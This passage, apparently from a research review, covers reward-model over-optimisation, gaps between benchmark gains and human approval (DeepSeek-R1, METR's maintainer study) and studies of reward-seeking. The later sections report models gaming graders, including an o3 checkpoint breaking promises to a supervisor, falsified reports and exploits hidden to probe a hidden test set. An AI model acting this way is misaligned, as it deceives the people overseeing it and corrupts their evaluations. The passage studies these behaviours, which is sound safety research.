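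Deciding where to stop is harder, because the proxy score keeps rising after human preference has peaked. Developers need human ratings or another outside test, just as training on majority answers needed a few problems with known solutions. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n selection, twice as many comparisons therefore justify about twice as many candidates.

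Averaging several reward models reduces errors that only one of them makes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes this as a practical remedy. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models cuts the typical error by 18%, and averaging a thousand cuts it by only 23%. Averaging would not remove a preference for flattery or familiar text that all the models share.

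Developers can also correct a known bias directly, but this may create other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its results on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

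They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem or does harm, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The test has to include answers from the model after optimisation and track several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

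Fresh human comparisons address the cause of extremal errors, because raters judge the kinds of answer that the model now produces. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run into k equal stretches and training a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up, this increases the final reward by

b · d · log k.

In the earlier example, a single run of reinforcement learning loses all its gain by d = 7.39. With four stretches, the reward at the same total distance would be 5.1. This estimate is optimistic because the formula must fail at some point as the stretches get shorter, and because retraining does not reduce regressional errors.

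Lambert's account of industry practice supports the general idea. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Comparisons of a model's own recent outputs are especially useful for training it, but they are expensive. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, and teams may discard much of the early data because its quality is poor.

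### A fixed judge or an updated one

Because human comparisons are expensive to collect, developers have a reason to keep one reward model for many rounds or to have models supply the new comparisons. But a fixed reward model goes out of date as the language model begins to produce answers unlike any that the raters compared, and the raters' preferences may change. Each round of optimisation can also make the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

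Updating the judge from the model's own outputs requires no new human labels, but the judge's standard is no longer fixed. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes self-rewarding models, which grade their own answers and then train on the grades. Song also reports that language models used as judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family, and recommends judges from a different family. If such a judge learns from answers it already favours, its standard can shift with the model, as the drifting judge's did in the earlier experiment. A judge from another family avoids this bias but may share others, such as a preference for long answers.

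Developers can reduce both risks by updating the judge with human comparisons of the latest outputs and keeping some older comparisons aside to detect changes in the judge. The loop is then no longer purely synthetic, although the human contribution can be small, since 10,000 comparisons contain at most 10,000 bits. The older comparisons cannot show whether a change means that the judge has become less accurate or that people now want something different. To find out, developers have to ask people again, preferably including some who are unfamiliar with the model's answers.

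## Cases where ability rises and human approval does not

A model can get better at its task while people like its output no more than before. The fault may lie with the score, with people's preferences, or with neither. This differs from what happens when developers over-optimise a reward model, where the score rises while the quality of the answers falls.

### Four readings of the gap

Suppose a model's score rises for a year while people's ratings of its answers stay flat. There are at least four explanations, and we would expect different evidence for each.

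| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The gain is illusory | Results do not improve on new tests that had no part in training |
| The gain is real but serves another aim | New tests improve, and people who need that ability rate the model higher while others do not |
| The preference was a poor yardstick | Raters change their minds when they have more time, the correct answer or the results of acting on the advice |
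| People will come to like the result | The same people rate the same outputs higher after using the model for a while, for reasons they can explain |

Several explanations can be true at once, because different outputs can fall short for different reasons. Sometimes an outside standard settles whether an output is good. AlphaZero's style of play was unfamiliar, but it won its games, so a spectator's dislike of a move was no evidence that the move was bad.

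The fourth reading is the hardest to test because, as the example of cats and dogs showed, a model can raise approval by changing people's tastes without making better pictures. Asking the same people again a year later would not distinguish learning from habit. A better test would explain the unfamiliar output to newcomers without giving them long exposure to it. A chess player who comes to admire an odd move after seeing why it wins has learned something, but people whose ratings change only after long exposure may just have got used to the output.

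### Three senses of preference

"Human preference" can mean what someone picks in the moment, what they would pick after careful thought, or what is actually good for them. Someone with a medical question may at first choose a confident, reassuring answer, then prefer a more cautious one after spending an hour with other sources. The answer that is actually good for them is the one that leads to better treatment, even if they never find out which one that was.

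People's momentary choices, considered judgements and interests can differ, so a score can match one and drift from another. The thumbs-up ratings that helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users recorded momentary choices, not considered judgements. A reward for medically correct answers could serve people's interests while making the answers less pleasant to read.

Considered judgements are harder to collect than momentary choices because raters need time and the means to check. Nobody can directly observe what is in a person's interest, so researchers can only measure outcomes that usually go with it, such as whether a student can later solve similar problems alone. These outcomes are proxies too.

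### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) started with a 671-billion-parameter model trained on web pages and e-books, and gave it no worked examples before reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a fixed rule rewarded correct results and the required format equally.

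Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Choosing the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. The model also solved 88.1% of the problems from a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad. The olympiad took place after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers cannot explain that result.

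Meanwhile, the model's reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its training data. The reward did not depend on language, so nothing in training discouraged the mixing, as expected from premise C1 of the counterargument.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. They measured its effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. Adding the reward kept it consistent. Mathematics results were about the same either way, and programming results were slightly worse with the reward. At least in that model, mixing languages contributed little to ability, and rewarding consistent language made the reasoning more readable with little loss of ability.

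DeepSeek-R1 was trained in four stages from the same base model as R1-Zero. The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-R1 after each stage. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
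|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning and consistent language | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 varied examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After final reinforcement learning, partly on preference scores | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

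Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points, but one preference score rose by only 6 points and the other fell by 4. The final training stage added less than 2 points on AIME but 17 to 26 on the preference tests, so ability and approval responded to different rewards. The finished model roughly matched R1-Zero on AIME but did worse on GPQA Diamond and scored about 9 points lower on the Chinese olympiad, at 78.8%. Making the model more agreeable may have reduced some of its ability, though too much changed between the two models to be sure.

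The preference scores are limited evidence of human approval because the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. It saw only the final summary of each answer, so the mixed languages in R1-Zero's reasoning cannot explain its low scores. A more likely cause is that its summaries gave only the result. The final jump is also suspect because training may have prepared R1 for this kind of judge. The reward model for helpfulness learned from comparisons that another DeepSeek model had made using ArenaHard's prompt format.

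Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on such rewards could raise the reward while programming results fell, as in the over-optimisation curves. They also had the readable examples written in the first person, because users find that style more engaging, but they acknowledge that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should. If so, users approve of the style in the moment even though it works somewhat against their interests.

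The second reading fits R1-Zero best. The model is very useful to someone who only needs the answer to a hard problem, but less useful to someone who needs to follow the working. The third reading is less convincing because readable reasoning helps people find mistakes, which makes it more than a matter of taste.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software offers a more direct comparison, because a project's maintainers decide every day which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to accept. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and counts a model's change as correct if it passes a set of tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers did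 not know whether a model or a person had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR treated the other 32% as noise in the judgements and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the similarly adjusted pass rate. Without the adjustments, the gap was 35 points.

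The maintainers' reasons support more than one reading. Some changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, so in those cases the measured gain was not real. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the model had gained a real ability without meeting the maintainers' other requirements. The rejected human changes give some support to the third reading, because they show that maintainers do not always agree with earlier decisions. But fussiness about details probably does not explain the whole gap. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half of what the tests suggested.

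Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of test-passing changes in the sample rose from 51 to 60, but the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly moved. The newer model produced working but poor-quality solutions to many problems that the older one had failed outright. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly in quality, so the gap was not permanent.

The study does not establish a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their changes after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model dates from 2025. The evidence that the gap was widening is weak. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test results, but this difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

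METR's earlier studies support the same conclusion. One compared test results with METR staff's reviews of a single model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 lines of changes, compared with about 17 in the later study. Another study found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems.

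A benchmark can also score whether a maintainer would accept a code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such benchmark, from the coding company Cognition. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions.

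Such criteria measure much more of what maintainers want than tests do, but they are still a proxy, and a model that trains on them could learn to satisfy their wording without giving maintainers what they want. They also record the standards of one period, and METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more code. If maintainers come to accept wordy code because they no longer read it, approval will rise toward the test score even though the code is no better.

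### Training a model to serve its grader

So far, the gap has come from qualities that the score missed. Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for reward and one that aims to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task correctly.

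Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated what the grader rewards from what users prefer by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

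Giving the two sides opposite preferences was essential. In earlier trials, the documents described only one side, and models inferred that the others wanted the same. With opposite preferences, the measure is

logit R(grader wants the style, users do not) − logit R(users want the style, grader does not),

where R is the rate at which the model uses the style and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

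The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They tested three harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later checkpoints more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the documents described a conflict between two of those other sources.

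They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the preferences are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the measure above, the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave similar results. The late checkpoint already broke most of its promises before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

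Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also shifted further towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short. The method also made mistakes. A model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because that training was too weak. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the pseudonymous researcher vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean that the model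 does not seek reward or that the documents did not work well. Reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but nobody knows how often it does.

### Why varied training may favour it

A short calculation shows how the habit could spread. Let s be the share of a model's answers that result from reasoning about the grader, with average reward r₁, and let r₀ be the average reward of the rest. If training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η · reward), with η small, then one round changes s by about

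η · s · (1 − s) · (r₁ − r₀).

The share grows when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that anticipates them gets more reward. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, reasoning about the grader may get no more reward than working on the task, and the share stays the same.

Variety in the training tasks matters because different tasks reward different habits. Suppose a habit starts in one answer in 10,000, and each round in which it helps raises its odds by 1%. If it helps on every kind of task, it reaches 68% of answers after 1,000 rounds. A habit that helps on only one kind of task in ten helps in 100 of those rounds and stays below 0.03%. If training used only that one kind of task, the narrow habit would also reach 68%.

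Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, develops a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts very rare. Developers usually add variety to make a model's abilities more general, so this could increase both ability and reward-seeking. However, doing what people intend also works across tasks, and variety favours reward-seeking over it only where graders make mistakes that a model can predict.

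### Does greater ability help or hurt?

Reward-seeking matters more in a capable model, partly because it is better at finding the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader rewards the wrong thing on 5% of tasks. A weak model that recognises one in ten of these mistakes can exploit the grader on 0.5% of tasks, and a strong model that recognises nine in ten can do so on 4.5%. If the strong model also does much better on the remaining tasks, its average approval may rise, hiding the exploited cases.

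*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to. OpenAI observes that more capable models also appear more aware of their situation, including whether they are being tested. New tests are therefore weaker evidence for distinguishing the four readings, because a model may recognise and exploit those tests too. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such behaviour increasingly resembles a general motive to score well, but acknowledges that its account of where this could lead is speculative.

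The opposing case is that more capable models also understand people better. A weak model may ignore a request because it misread it, an error that greater ability corrects. Højmark and colleagues themselves expect capable models to represent users, developers and graders more clearly. There is also evidence that training can lead models to use this understanding well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them.

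But a model can predict what people want and still not act on it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late o3 checkpoint correctly recalled that OpenAI's leadership would count a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would check only the tests, and broke the promise. Better understanding would not have changed that choice. The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a different reward might have changed it, but their tests also have graders, so a reward-seeking model could do well on them too. Repeating the invented-documents experiment on their models would show whether the models still behave well when the grader appears to reward something else.
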